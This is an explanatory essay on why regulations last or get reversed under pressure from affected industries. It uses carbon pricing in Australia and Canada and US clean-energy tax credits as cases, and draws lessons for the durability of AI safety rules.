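# Will AI safety rules survive backlash from groups whose income depends on AI?

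## Why some regulations last and others are reversed

An AI safety rule is a legal duty meant to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as a duty to test a powerful system before releasing it. The European Union and several American states have adopted such rules since 2024, and companies that build or use AI have kept fighting some of them after they became law. AI law is too new to show how these fights usually end, but environmental and energy regulation has a much longer record. Since about 1970, governments have imposed costs on coal, oil, car and power companies to benefit the wider public. Those companies, often with support from their workers and home regions, have repeatedly gotten some of those costs reduced.

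### Durability and reversal

Durability is how long a rule keeps its legal force and its practical effect after a government adopts it. A law can keep its legal force for years after officials have stopped applying it. A reversal is any loss of force after adoption, and it takes five forms.

The plainest way to reverse a rule is to repeal it, as Australia's parliament did in 2014 when it abolished the country's carbon price two years after it began. A government can also keep a rule but weaken it. In the decade after the oil shocks of the 1970s, countries with majoritarian elections, where one party usually governs alone, cut their fuel taxes by 20 to 40 percent in real terms, according to a review of research by Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), in *Institutions and Climate Change*. A government can also delay a rule, as the European Union has twice done with its law against importing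 goods from newly deforested land. It can stop enforcing a rule by removing the penalty for breaking it. Since 2025, for example, American carmakers that miss federal fuel-economy standards have faced a fine of zero dollars. Finally, a higher level of government can override a lower one, as Congress did in 2025 when it voted to revoke the federal permission that let California phase out new petrol cars.

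A rule that lasts may still be a bad one. Schaub, Tosun and Jordan (2024), in *Climate Action through Policy Expansion and/or Dismantling*, note that governments have found it harder to dismantle "anti-climate" policies, such as fossil fuel subsidies, than climate policies. When a rule's costs exceed its benefits, repeal is the right outcome. The people who bear those costs may be the first to notice, but they will also fight a rule whose benefits well exceed its costs.

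### Why small groups organise and large ones do not

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for why some regulations last and others are reversed. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he showed that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if they are all rational and would all gain.

Suppose a rule costs five firms $100 million each and gives 100 million people $10 each. The total benefit is $1 billion and the total cost is $500 million, so the rule is worth having. If one firm can raise the chance of repeal by ten percentage points by spending $5 million on lobbyists and lawyers, its expected saving is $10 million, twice what it spends, even if the other four firms do nothing. A citizen who wants to keep the rule has $10 at stake. If a letter to a legislator takes half an hour and raises the rule's chance of survival by one in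 a million, which is a generous estimate, it is worth a thousandth of a cent to the writer. And if the rule survives, the citizen gets the $10 whether or not they wrote.

Let *v* be what one member stands to gain or lose, *p* the amount by which the member's own effort changes the odds, and *c* the cost of that effort. A self-interested member acts alone only if *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. The firm meets this condition because 0.1 × $100 million is more than $5 million. The citizen's *p* and *v* are both too small to meet it, even though the public as a whole has twice as much at stake as the firms do.

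Olson expected members of small groups to stop contributing before they reach the level that would be best for the group, and the largest member to contribute more than its fair share. Large groups do sometimes organise, but they need either compulsion or a benefit that only members receive. Olson's example is the American Medical Association, which attracted doctors with medical journals and help against malpractice suits and gained political power as a by-product. An association that already exists for such a reason can start lobbying at little extra cost.

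Counts of lobbying groups fit the argument fairly well, though they measure which interests are present and are weak evidence of who wins. In a congressional index from the late 1940s that Olson cites, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Many trade associations were small. Of the 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on political analysis, gives later figures from a directory of Washington representatives. Of nearly 14,000 organised interests in 2006, about 52 percent were corporations, trade associations and professional bodies, 4 percent were public-interest groups and 1 percent were unions.

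Olson was more cautious than many who cite the book about how often business wins. A single industry tends to get its way on a tariff or a tax loophole because it is usually the only organised force on that question. Business as a whole, however, has the usual problems of a large group, and Olson observed that it had failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of welfare programmes. A technical rule that only one industry watches therefore seems more vulnerable to reversal than a rule that has become a national question.

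### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Under Olson's logic alone, laws against air pollution would hardly exist. In a 1980 book on regulation, the political scientist James Q. Wilson accounted for them by considering who benefits from a rule as well as who bears its costs. Both benefits and costs can fall on a few or spread over many, which gives four combinations. The examples below come from *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021), which builds a theory of climate politics on Wilson's scheme.

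| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: antitrust law | Client politics: farm subsidies |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: clean air law | Majoritarian politics: labour regulation |

Most safety and environmental rules belong in the lower left cell, with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. Wilson called the politics there entrepreneurial because somebody has to rouse a public that would not organise by itself. That person might be a campaigner, a journalist or an ambitious senator, and a disaster or scandal helps a great deal. These rules are vulnerable to reversal because public attention may last only long enough to pass a law, while the firms that bear its costs keep paying every year.

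*Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that Wilson's two axes, who bears the costs and who gains, can't be a fixed starting point because legislators partly decide both when they design a policy. The chapter instead sorts policies by whether supporters and opponents have organised. The objection is fair, and if legislators can choose where costs and benefits fall, they can design a rule to have fewer opponents or more supporters. The chapter also qualifies Olson's argument by adding that politicians will sometimes serve an unorganised public because they fear that voters may become angry later.

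### How a rule changes its own politics

A rule changes the interests of the people it affects, and those people then influence what happens to the rule. Political scientists call this policy feedback. The classic examples are welfare programmes. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, created millions of beneficiaries, and conservatives made no effort to repeal it after it became law.

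Energy policy has produced some similar feedback. Campos and colleagues report that guaranteed prices for renewable power in Germany helped to create about 338,500 jobs, more than the coal industry had. When the governing coalition tried to cut the payments in 2012, they were costing German consumers about €7 billion a year. The upper house, which represents the states, blocked the cut, and states with many renewable-energy jobs led the opposition. Britain, which has a majoritarian system and no comparable bargaining between industry and government, retreated from its own subsidies when they cost about £1 billion. The two countries differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause, but it suggests that the checks that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to undo.

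Regulation starts from a weaker position than a pension or a subsidy because, as Schaub and colleagues point out, it puts direct and visible costs on its targets in return for diffuse and uncertain benefits. People who avoid illness because a power station fitted a filter will never find out that it helped them, whereas pensioners know what their pension is worth.

Feedback can therefore run against a rule, and the political scientist Eric Patashnik has studied that side of it most closely. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, argues that policies provoke a backlash when, among other things, they impose losses or overreach. The organised part of such a backlash is countermobilisation: opposition that a rule itself provokes after adoption. In the summary of SoRelle (2025), in *Countermobilization*, a review of the book, three things have to line up:

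- a motive, which comes mostly from the design of the policy and from who believes they have lost by it;
- the means, such as money, staff and an existing organisation;
- an opportunity, such as a court, a state government or a faction in Congress that is willing to listen.

The American system has many such openings, so a group that loses in one place can try another. Patashnik tested the idea on cases where a backlash came, including health care, trade and gun control, and on cases where it did not, such as the rescue of the savings-and-loan banks. A count of articles in *The New York Times* from 1960 to 2019 also shows backlash growing more common since the 1970s, which Patashnik attributes partly to the polarisation of the two parties. Newspaper mentions are a loose measure, because journalists may now use the word more often for the same kind of opposition. Backlash does not always lead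 to reversal. Opponents fought the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, for a decade, and it is still in force.

SoRelle, who admires the book, doubts that "backlash" should cover firms or patients who mobilise over money. SoRelle considers that ordinary interest-group politics and would keep the word for groups that fear losing status. The distinction matters for predicting who will mobilise, since people can fight hard over status with no money at stake. It matters less for predicting whether a rule will last, because a company lobbying to escape a cost can bring down a rule as effectively as an angry movement can.

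### Owners of assets with something to lose

Olson and Wilson treated the interested parties as more or less fixed, while Colgan and colleagues let them change over time. They divide asset owners into two groups, counting labour as an asset along with capital and land. One group owns climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, which lose value when governments cut emissions. The other owns climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, which lose value when governments fail to cut them.

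In the theory, a climate policy, or the warming that results from not having one, changes what the assets are worth. Wealth brings political power because owners can spend it on lobbying and because governments hesitate to damage a large industry even when nobody lobbies. The shift in power affects the next policy, which changes asset values again. If one side keeps more power for long enough, the other loses the wealth it used to influence policy, and policy reinforces itself. Otherwise, policy swings back and forth.

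People fight a regulation harder when they cannot easily leave the business it threatens. A bank can sell its oil shares in an afternoon, but a coal miner who retrains may have to take a lower wage, and a coal town cannot move. Colgan and colleagues use the term "existential politics" for conflicts in which something central to a person's or a firm's life faces complete elimination, rather than a loss of some income. They cite one estimate that holding warming to 2°C could strand $4 trillion of fossil-fuel assets, and another that the five largest private oil companies spend over $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

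The evidence for the other half of the theory is much thinner. Colgan and colleagues expected owners of vulnerable assets to organise in favour of cutting emissions, and pointed to early signs such as a 2017 letter to the G20 governments from investors with $22 trillion in assets. Five years after the theory was published, van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) observe in *Housing and the politics of climate adaptation* that this has mostly not happened. Banks and insurers still finance fossil fuels and have left climate initiatives, ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, and exposed American coastal states still elect politicians who deny climate change.

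Their own study is of Dutch housing, which they chose because a coalition of vulnerable owners ought to appear there if it appears anywhere. They estimate that climate-related damage to Dutch homes will reach €36 billion to €91 billion by 2050, much of it from sinking soil that cracks foundations. Owners have mobilised, but chiefly to keep house prices up and pass their losses to the state. "Asset owners protect their assets, not the planet," they conclude. Olson's reasoning helps explain this. A Dutch homeowner can do almost nothing about global emissions, but a public fund that pays owners to repair their foundations is a realistic goal.

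Evidence from one country's housing market is not conclusive, but an unfavourable result counts for a good deal when the conditions were favourable. It is safer to assume that people who would lose from a rule will reliably fight it, while people who would lose without it may seek compensation or a bailout instead of defending it.

### How often climate rules fall

Most such rules nevertheless survive. Schaub and colleagues used the Climate Policy Database, which lists national climate policies and whether each is still in force, to compare adoptions with terminations from 2000 to 2023, and found that adoptions far outnumbered terminations. Non-European members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, ended policies more often than European members did. Terminations were concentrated in two periods. The rise from 2012 to 2014 came mostly from Australia, after a change of government,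 while the rise in 2020 occurred across all groups of countries. Schaub and colleagues leave open whether the pandemic contributed to the 2020 rise.

Terminations come in waves, and a hostile new government can end many rules at once, so a low average termination rate understates the risk to any single rule in the years when that risk is highest.

Counting terminations also misses most of the five forms of reversal. Termination is the most severe form, and a policy that a government has postponed, diluted or stopped enforcing still appears in the database as in force. The fuel taxes that lost 20 to 40 percent of their value after the 1970s would all have counted as still in force. Campos and colleagues cite a figure that 81 percent of the climate instruments the European Union has adopted since 1992 remain in force. This figure has the same weakness, because the EU has kept its overall direction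 by constantly revising and recombining the individual instruments.

A second problem is that many of the surviving policies place little burden on anyone. The database includes strategy documents and roadmaps as well as laws. It listed 375 United States policies in 2023, the most of any country, but 36 percent of them were informational and 23 percent were voluntary. Few people have a reason to seek the repeal of a voluntary programme. The survival rate for rules that impose a real burden is probably lower than the overall rate, though nobody seems to have measured it.

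Newer evidence suggests that climate policy has fared worse since 2023 than before. The OECD's *The Climate Action Monitor 2025* (2025), which measures both the number and strictness of policies, found that climate policy across its 50 countries grew by only 1 percent in 2024. The OECD dates the slowdown to 2021 and says that the pandemic can no longer explain it. Eco-Business' *As COP30 approaches, US policy reversals are slowing global climate momentum* reports that Inevitable Policy Response, a forecasting group, counted 30 percent more policy announcements in 2025 than in 2024. Supportive announcements fell by 7.5 percent, while those that slow or reverse climate action rose by 575 percent, which implies that there were very few of them in 2024. If every announcement belonged to one of these two types, the unfavourable share rose from about 6 percent to about a third.

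The United States accounts for much of the retreat from climate policy, but not all of it. Axios' *The world's great climate collapse* (2026) also lists Canada, and Climate Action Tracker's *New Zealand* describes three years of systematic rollbacks there. Supporters of the old rules have fought back, largely through the courts. Challenges to federal rollbacks, funding freezes and similar measures made up 20 percent of American climate cases filed in 2025, up from 13 percent during Donald Trump's first term, according to a London School of Economics analysis reported in Inside Climate News' *Trump's 'Unprecedented' Regulatory Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Protective Climate Lawsuits*. As Campos and colleagues argue, institutions can make a reversal harder, but they cannot stop a government that is willing to accept the difficulty.

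### Four kinds of AI safety rule

Different AI safety rules impose costs on different groups, so they are likely to meet different opposition. The two most important groups are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use systems built by someone else.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
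| Disclosure | Publishing safety plans, reporting serious incidents | Frontier developers, mostly in staff time and legal exposure |
| Testing and audit | Checking a model for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders examine the work | Frontier developers, in fees and possibly in later releases |
| Duties on deployers | Assessing risks and informing people when AI helps decide about a job, a loan or medical care | Employers, banks, hospitals, public agencies and the firms that sell to them |
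| Limits on development | Capping, pausing or banning the training of some systems | Frontier developers and their investors, chip makers, data-centre owners, and the workers and regions that depend on them |

Disclosure and audit rules closely fit Wilson's entrepreneurial category, because a few developers pay for them and the benefit spreads over everyone. Disclosure costs developers the least, so it gives them the weakest motive to seek repeal. Audits cost more, but they also create business for auditors, who would lose it if the rule were repealed. Auditors could come to defend the rule as German wind and solar firms defended the payments they received.

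Duties on deployers spread the cost over many organisations, most of which would lose only a little. Banks, hospitals and retailers can still lobby on an AI bill through trade associations they already joined for other reasons, although Olson's reasoning implies that such a group would stay quiet. The beneficiaries are also easier to identify than those of other rules, since a rejected job applicant knows about the rejection, even if the part that software played is unclear.

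Limits on development come closest to existential politics. A cap on training could wipe out much of the value of a company whose worth depends on building the next model, and of data centres that have few other uses. The people such a limit would protect are hard to organise because they do not yet know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same point about future victims of gun violence.

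## Carbon prices in Australia and Canada: compensated, then repealed

A carbon price charges polluters for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, so they save money by emitting less. It also raises energy prices, which voters notice, so governments that adopt one usually hand back much of the money. Australia did this in 2012 and Canada in 2019. Australia's parliament repealed its carbon price after two years. After six years, Canada dropped the part that households paid but kept the part that factories and oil companies pay.

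### What Australia charged and what it gave back

From July 2012, Australia's Labor government charged large polluters A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases. A few hundred businesses paid, mostly power companies, mines, smelters, gas suppliers and landfill operators with sites that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year. The scheme covered about 60 percent of the country's emissions. Farmers paid nothing, and neither did motorists on their petrol. The price was due to rise slightly faster than inflation until 2015, when firms would begin trading permits at a market price.

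Manufacturers that competed with foreign firms got most of their permits free. For the most carbon-intensive activities, such as aluminium smelting, free permits covered 94.5 percent of the industry's average emissions per unit of output. For a second tier, they covered 66 percent. An average smelter therefore paid for 5.5 percent of its emissions, or about A$1.27 per tonne emitted. It still saved the full A$23 for each tonne it cut, because its free permits depended on how much metal it made, not how much it polluted.

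The dirtiest coal power stations, most of them in Victoria, were due to receive about A$5.5 billion in cash and free permits over several years. The government feared that a sudden fall in the stations' value would bankrupt their owners and threaten the power supply. Critics replied that generators could pass much of the carbon price on to customers anyway.

To compensate households, Labor raised the income at which people start paying tax from A$6,000 to A$18,200 and increased pensions and family benefits. The Treasury expected the average household to pay A$9.90 more a week and receive A$10.10 a week in compensation.

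### How the Australian price fell

Days before the 2010 election, Prime Minister Julia Gillard said, "There will be no carbon tax under the government I lead." The election left her Labor Party without a majority, and it agreed on a carbon price with the Greens and independents whose votes it needed. Opponents could now attack the broken promise as well as the cost of the policy. Tony Abbott, who led the conservative Coalition, toured factories and shops for two years promising to "axe the tax".

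The Minerals Council of Australia and other trade associations also paid for advertisements against the carbon price in 2011, although some of the firms they represented would get free permits. The permits reduced the cost for trade-exposed firms, but having no carbon price would cost them even less. The associations had reason to think advertising could work. In 2010, mining companies had spent about A$22 million campaigning against a planned tax on their profits, and within weeks Labor had replaced its prime minister and cut the tax.

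Electricity bills also contributed to the repeal. They had been rising for years, mainly because network companies were spending heavily on poles and wires. The carbon price then added about 10 percent, and Abbott could blame it for the whole increase.

Opponents had a reasonable case against the existing price. By 2013 European permits cost around €5, so Australian firms were paying several times as much as European ones, even though Australia produces little more than 1 percent of world emissions. But this was a reason to lower the price, not to repeal it. Kevin Rudd, who replaced Gillard as Labor leader in June 2013, promised to start trading a year early and link the market to Europe's, which would have cut the price to about A$6.

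In September the Coalition won 90 of the 150 seats in the lower house. Abbott treated the result as a verdict on carbon pricing, but voters were also tired of infighting in Labor, which had changed leader twice in just over three years.

He also needed the Senate's approval. Its new members did not take their seats until July 2014, and in March Labor and the Greens used their old majority to reject the repeal. Australians elect the Senate by proportional representation, and in the new Senate small parties held the balance of power. The most important was led by Clive Palmer, a mining magnate whose nickel refinery was liable for the carbon price. Palmer's senators wanted a guarantee that energy companies would pass the savings on to customers. Once they had it, the repeal passed by 39 votes to 32.

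Palmer backed the repeal but refused to abolish several of Labor's other climate measures, which is the main reason they survived. The Senate rejected two bills to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public investor with A$10 billion for renewable energy and efficiency projects. Closing it would have saved the budget little, because it expected its loans to be repaid. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which gives research and development grants, also survived but lost part of its funding.

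The renewable energy target was more vulnerable. It required electricity retailers to buy a set amount of power from large renewable projects, rising to 41,000 gigawatt-hours by 2020. Demand for power had fallen since parliament set that figure, so it would have made up well over the intended 20 percent of supply, and owners of existing power stations wanted it cut. The government could not get a deep cut through the Senate, but while it argued for one, investors stopped financing new wind and solar farms, which did much of the damage an actual cut would have done. In 2015 Labor and the renewable industry accepted 33,000 gigawatt-hours to end the uncertainty. The separate subsidy for rooftop solar panels, which more than a million households had already installed, did not change.

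Households also kept their compensation. Abbott had promised to abolish the carbon price but keep the first round of tax cuts, and the A$18,200 tax-free threshold that the carbon price had funded stayed in place after the repeal. This is probably the clearest design error in the Australian case, because households that would keep their tax cuts either way had no financial reason to defend the carbon price and would save on electricity if it was repealed.

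### Canada's fuel charge and rebate

Canada's federal government priced carbon in two ways, with a fuel charge on the petrol, natural gas and other fuels that households and small businesses buy, and an industrial price on large emitters. Ottawa imposed them only in provinces without an adequate system of their own, so the fuel charge at first covered four of the ten provinces. The charge began in 2019 at C$20 a tonne, and the government later planned to raise it to C$170 by 2030. By 2024 it was C$80, or nearly 18 cents on a litre of petrol.

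Most of the money went back to households. The rebate depended on a family's size and province, not on how much fuel it burned, so a family that drove less still got the full amount. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who costs policies for legislators, estimated that about 80 percent of households got back more than they paid. Opponents preferred another estimate from the same office, which included the effect on wages and investment income and found that the average household lost money. The office later found that it had wrongly included the carbon price on industry in that estimate, and published smaller losses.

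In October 2023 the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suspended the charge on heating oil for three years. There was a case for relief, because heating oil costs more than natural gas and many of its users are poor. But those users are concentrated in the Atlantic provinces, where Trudeau's Liberals held most of the seats, while people in the Conservative prairies heat with gas. Other provinces demanded the same treatment, and Saskatchewan stopped collecting the charge on household gas. The government had conceded that the charge was hurting people, after four years of telling voters that the rebate left most of them better off.

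Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, took up Abbott's slogan, "axe the tax", and by the end of 2024 his party led the polls by about twenty points. Trudeau resigned, and Mark Carney, who had long supported carbon pricing, succeeded him in March 2025. Carney cut the fuel charge to zero on his first day in office and won an election the following month. The cut required only a cabinet order, so no one could delay it as the Senate could in Australia.

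The rebate ended when the charge did. According to Environmental Defence's *Prime Minister Carney’s Environmental and Climate Rollbacks*, citing the C.D. Howe Institute, low-income Canadians lost an average of C$289 to C$934 a year, depending on their province. Unlike Australians, they had a direct financial interest in keeping the carbon price, but no large movement of rebate recipients formed to defend it.

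### Whether people knew, and whether knowing helped

In 2022 Matto Mildenberger and three other political scientists published a study of whether Canadians had noticed the rebate. They surveyed the same people up to five times between February 2019, before the charge began, and May 2020. The panel started with 3,313 people in five provinces, and 899 of them answered every survey. Ontario and Saskatchewan had the federal charge and rebate. British Columbia, Quebec and, at first, Alberta had their own carbon prices.

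Support hardly changed, ending within two points of its starting level in Ontario and rising five points to 32 percent in Saskatchewan. Soon after the first rebates, 55 percent of people in Ontario and 75 percent in Saskatchewan knew that they had received one. The average guess at the rebate's size was also too low, at C$268 in Saskatchewan against a true average of C$444, and C$149 in Ontario against C$217.

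The researchers then ran an experiment with 605 people in those two provinces. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a mock-up of their own tax return with their true rebate marked on it. This raised their estimates of the rebate but not their support for carbon pricing, which changed by −0.03 on a four-point scale, well within the margin of error. It also made people, especially Conservatives, less likely to believe that the rebate covered their costs. The evidence for this last effect is weaker, because it is only just statistically significant.

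Switzerland has paid a similar rebate since 2008 as a discount on health insurance. In a survey of 1,050 residents, 85 percent did not know they received it. When the researchers asked half the sample to look up their insurance forms and showed them the discount, support for the existing tax rose by about 0.19 points on a four-point scale, but support for raising the tax did not change. The margin of error in the Canadian experiment allows a gain of at most about 0.17, so an effect as large as the Swiss one is unlikely there, though a smaller one is possible.

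### Hidden compensation or party conflict

The fuel charge probably did not end just because people could not see their compensation. In the survey, many Canadians did not know about the rebate when it was a line on a tax return, but telling them about it made no measurable difference. In 2022 the government also began paying the rebate four times a year as a separate deposit, and in 2024 it renamed it the Canada Carbon Rebate, but the charge still became less popular. This was not a fair test, because the charge and the cost of living were both rising and some banks labelled the deposit obscurely. Even so, a better label probably would not have closed a twenty-point gap in the polls.

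*Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition* (Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley, 2023) reviews the wider research and finds that rebates raise support for carbon pricing when surveys describe them as proposals. There is little evidence that the actual rebates in Canada and Switzerland raised support, and simple partisan messages can erase the effect even in a survey. The review also cites estimates that American households would pay about US$80 a year to cut emissions, which implies a carbon price of US$2 to US$8 a tonne. If Australians and Canadians were willing to pay similar amounts, the carbon prices in both countries started well above what voters would accept.

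The other explanation, which has stronger survey evidence, is that party conflict would have ended the charge however Ottawa paid the rebate. At the end of the panel, 75 percent of Liberals in Ontario supported carbon pricing, compared with 32 percent of Conservatives. In Saskatchewan, 81 percent of Liberals and 13 percent of Conservatives supported it. Committed Conservative voters also gave lower estimates of their rebates. In British Columbia, by contrast, a centre-right government introduced the carbon tax in 2008. The main left-wing party campaigned against it in 2009, lost, and later accepted it. With neither big party committed to abolishing it, the tax lasted until 2025, when the province dropped it along with Ottawa.

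Party conflict seems to have made the charge a target, but it doesn't explain the timing of its abolition. The Liberals won the 2019 and 2021 elections with the charge in force. Inflation then surged in 2022, and the charge went up every April, which gave its opponents an annual occasion to attack it. The rising cost of living made the charge too politically damaging for the Liberals to defend, and they abolished the charge they had created because they expected to lose the next election otherwise.

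The visibility of the cost may have mattered more than the visibility of the compensation. Quebec makes fuel suppliers buy permits, and they pass the cost on in the price of petrol. Drivers there see no separate charge and get no household rebate, and Quebec's system has lasted longer than the federal one. Quebec's politics differ from the rest of Canada's in many ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

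### The industrial price in late 2026

Carney kept the industrial price, which covers about a third of Canada's emissions, according to the Government of Canada's *Discussion Paper Driving Effective Carbon Markets Canada*. Most provinces use a design much like Australia's free permits, in which a plant pays only for emissions above a standard set for its output. Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes and its standard is 90,000. At this year's price of C$95 a tonne, it owes C$950,000, whereas a tax on all its emissions would cost C$9.5 million. If it emits less than the standard, it earns credits it can sell to other plants.

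Canada kept the price but eased its terms. In May 2026, Carney and Danielle Smith, the premier of Alberta, Canada's main oil-producing province, agreed on a slower schedule of increases, which Ottawa then applied nationwide. ICAP's *Canada publishes new carbon price trajectory* (2026) and EY (2026) give the new figures.

| Year | Earlier schedule (C$ per tonne) | Schedule since May 2026 (C$ per tonne) |
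|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 110 | 95 |
| 2027 | 125 | 100 |
| 2028 | 140 | 100 |
| 2029 | 155 | 100 |
| 2030 | 170 | 115 |
| 2035 | none set | 130 |
| 2040 | none set | 140 |

The price in 2030 will be about a third lower than the government had planned. If inflation runs at 2 percent a year, the C$140 due in 2040 will be worth about C$106 in today's money.

Ottawa did get Alberta to agree to enforce a minimum credit price from 2030 and gradually tighten its standards. Torys' *A carbon and crude compromise* (2026) explains that Alberta had frozen its carbon price at C$95, but firms there could meet their obligations for much less by buying credits. Testimony on openparliament.ca put the price of those credits at C$30 to C$40. When Prime Minister Carney announced the deal, he conceded that Canada's credit markets "are not working" because there were too many cheap credits. In exchange for Alberta's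 commitments, he agreed to seek approval for a pipeline that would carry at least a million barrels of the province's oil a day towards Asia, on condition that the oil industry builds a very large carbon capture project.

The agreement is also designed to discourage repeal. The two governments will share the cost of contracts that protect investors if the carbon price falls below an agreed level. These contracts cover up to 75 million tonnes of emission cuts. Blakes' *Implementation of the Canada Alberta MOU* reports that a government that repeals its carbon pricing law, or fails to keep its pricing commitments, must take on the whole liability. If a repeal left investors C$100 a tonne short, the contracts could cost C$7.5 billion. But the deterrent would be weaker if the agreement's C$600 million cap on each side's investment also limits what a repealing government would owe, because a determined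 government could easily afford that amount.

Environmental analysts think Ottawa conceded too much. The Canadian Climate Institute, a research body, had asked for credits to be worth C$130 by 2030, but the deal aims for that price in 2040. The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (2026) reports that the institute concluded the benefits are "minimal".

Other provinces are now pressing for further concessions. Bush (2026) notes that Saskatchewan has stopped collecting an industrial carbon price, even though federal policy is to step in where a province falls short. In the autumn, Ontario's large industrial electricity users met energy officials and warned that their power prices would rise by 147 percent over three years. Findlay (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that two weeks later the province proposed cutting industrial carbon charges by C$800 million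 between 2027 and 2031. The meeting may not have caused the proposal, since officials had probably begun drafting it earlier and the province's notice cites the lower federal minimum. That minimum makes the cut possible, so the concession to Alberta has already spread to Ontario. Ontario expects the change to add about 0.9 million tonnes of emissions in 2030.

Doug Ford, Ontario's premier, wants Carney to scrap the industrial carbon price because of American tariffs, and Poilievre also opposes it. Ottawa is keeping it for now. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canada's Net-Zero Action Agenda* (2026), which the government launched on December 3, lists "effective carbon markets" among the foundations of its climate policy.

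### Angry households and organised firms

The two parts of Canada's carbon price met different kinds of opposition. Households were not organised and never negotiated over the fuel charge. They could only vote, and one party gave them a simple way to vote against it. That kind of pressure can build for years with little effect and then end a policy in a day. Households' opposition also had little to do with who gained and lost, since most people paying the charge got back more than they paid.

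Industrial firms know what a rule costs them and have staff who can argue about the details. They have mostly asked for a slower schedule, a looser standard or an exemption, and they can ask for more each year. Ontario's power users welcomed the C$800 million and said they needed C$2.8 billion. Governments find such requests easier to grant than a repeal, because few voters know what an emissions standard is. Some firms also benefit from keeping the carbon price, including those that hold credits or plan to invest in carbon capture. AI safety rules mostly resemble the industrial half of the Canadian system. A duty to test or audit a model adds no visible charge to household bills, so technical concessions are more likely to weaken it than a voter revolt is.

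Australia's carbon price faced both kinds of opposition at once, as trade associations paid for advertisements and Abbott campaigned on electricity bills. Parliament repealed all of it. When Labor returned to power, it rebuilt only the part that covered industry. Since 2023, Australia's largest industrial sites have had to meet emissions limits that fall by 4.9 percent a year or buy credits for the excess. The law doesn't charge households directly, and it tightens a mechanism that Abbott's own coalition had created.

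## American clean-energy subsidies: money for opponents' districts, then repeal

Australia and Canada put a price on pollution and then compensated the people who paid it, while the United States tried to avoid a visible cost. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes. Its climate provisions were mostly tax credits, which cut the taxes of companies and households that built wind and solar farms, made batteries or bought electric cars. A developer that spent $100 million on a solar farm could typically take $30 million off its taxes. Republican districts received more than three-quarters of the resulting investment, but a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the credits in July 2025.

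### The theory behind the subsidies

The act's designers hoped the people who gained from its subsidies would defend it. The subsidies were an example of what Wilson called client politics, in which a small group gains and everyone pays. Farm subsidies, one of his examples, have lasted for generations.

Some Democrats expected voters to defend Biden's climate law because people would see a new factory, thank the party that had helped pay for it and keep that party in office. Others expected companies to lobby to protect their investments, whichever party was in power. The political scientist Alexander Gazmararian explains both ideas in a Heatmap interview, *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*. Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks*, published on election day in 2024, quotes the slogan "Carrots buy sticks" for a further idea, that green industries might support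 stricter rules once they had grown.

Most of the investment went to Republican districts, as the theory required. E2 (2024), a clean-energy business group, counted the large projects that companies had announced in the act's first two years and found 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs in Republican districts. Companies do not build everything they announce, so money already spent is a better measure. Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor Q4 2024 Update* (2025) put actual investment at $289 billion from mid-2022 to the end of 2024. Republicans held about half of all districts in 2025, and those districts received $223 billion of that investment, or 77 percent.

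By the 2024 election, sending money to opponents' districts seemed to be protecting the clean-energy credits. Eighteen House Republicans had asked Speaker Mike Johnson in August not to repeal them, and Johnson had promised to use a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer. Legal Planet called repeal "increasingly unlikely" and predicted that Biden's climate regulations would fall first.

Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) made a more detailed forecast in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* They scored House Republicans on the investment in their districts, how contested their seats were and their environmental voting records, and named 32 who might oppose a broad repeal. At the time, a few defections could defeat any bill. They warned that party leaders might win some of the 32 over, but still called large-scale repeal "a difficult political proposition".

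### What Congress removed and what it kept

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut the credits, was a budget package that extended the tax cuts of President Trump's first term and used savings on clean energy to cover part of the cost. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), which uses estimates from Congress's tax staff.

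| What the credit supports | What changed in July 2025 | Effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Buying electric vehicles | Ends for vehicles bought after September 2025 | Saves $190 billion by 2034 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency | Ends after December 2025 | Saves $99 billion by 2034 |
| New wind and solar farms | Developers must start building by 4 July 2026 or produce power by the end of 2027 | Saves $152 billion by 2033, including smaller changes to other sources |
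| New nuclear, geothermal and storage projects | Full credit continues for projects that start construction before 2033 | Included above |
| Making batteries and solar and wind parts | Continues, but ends sooner for wind parts and critical minerals | Saves $49 billion by 2033, about half the cost |
| Existing nuclear plants | Continues, with limits on foreign ties | None |
| Carbon capture | Continues, and rises for carbon that firms reuse | Costs $11 billion more by 2033 |
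| Biofuels | Continues to 2029 instead of 2027 | Costs $26 billion more by 2034 |
| Hydrogen | Plants must start construction before 2028 instead of 2033 | Saves $6 billion by 2034 |

Car buyers, homeowners and wind and solar developers lost the most. Biofuel producers gained, and Congress created a credit for the coal that steelmakers use. Wind and solar farms that had begun construction before 2025 kept their older credits in full.

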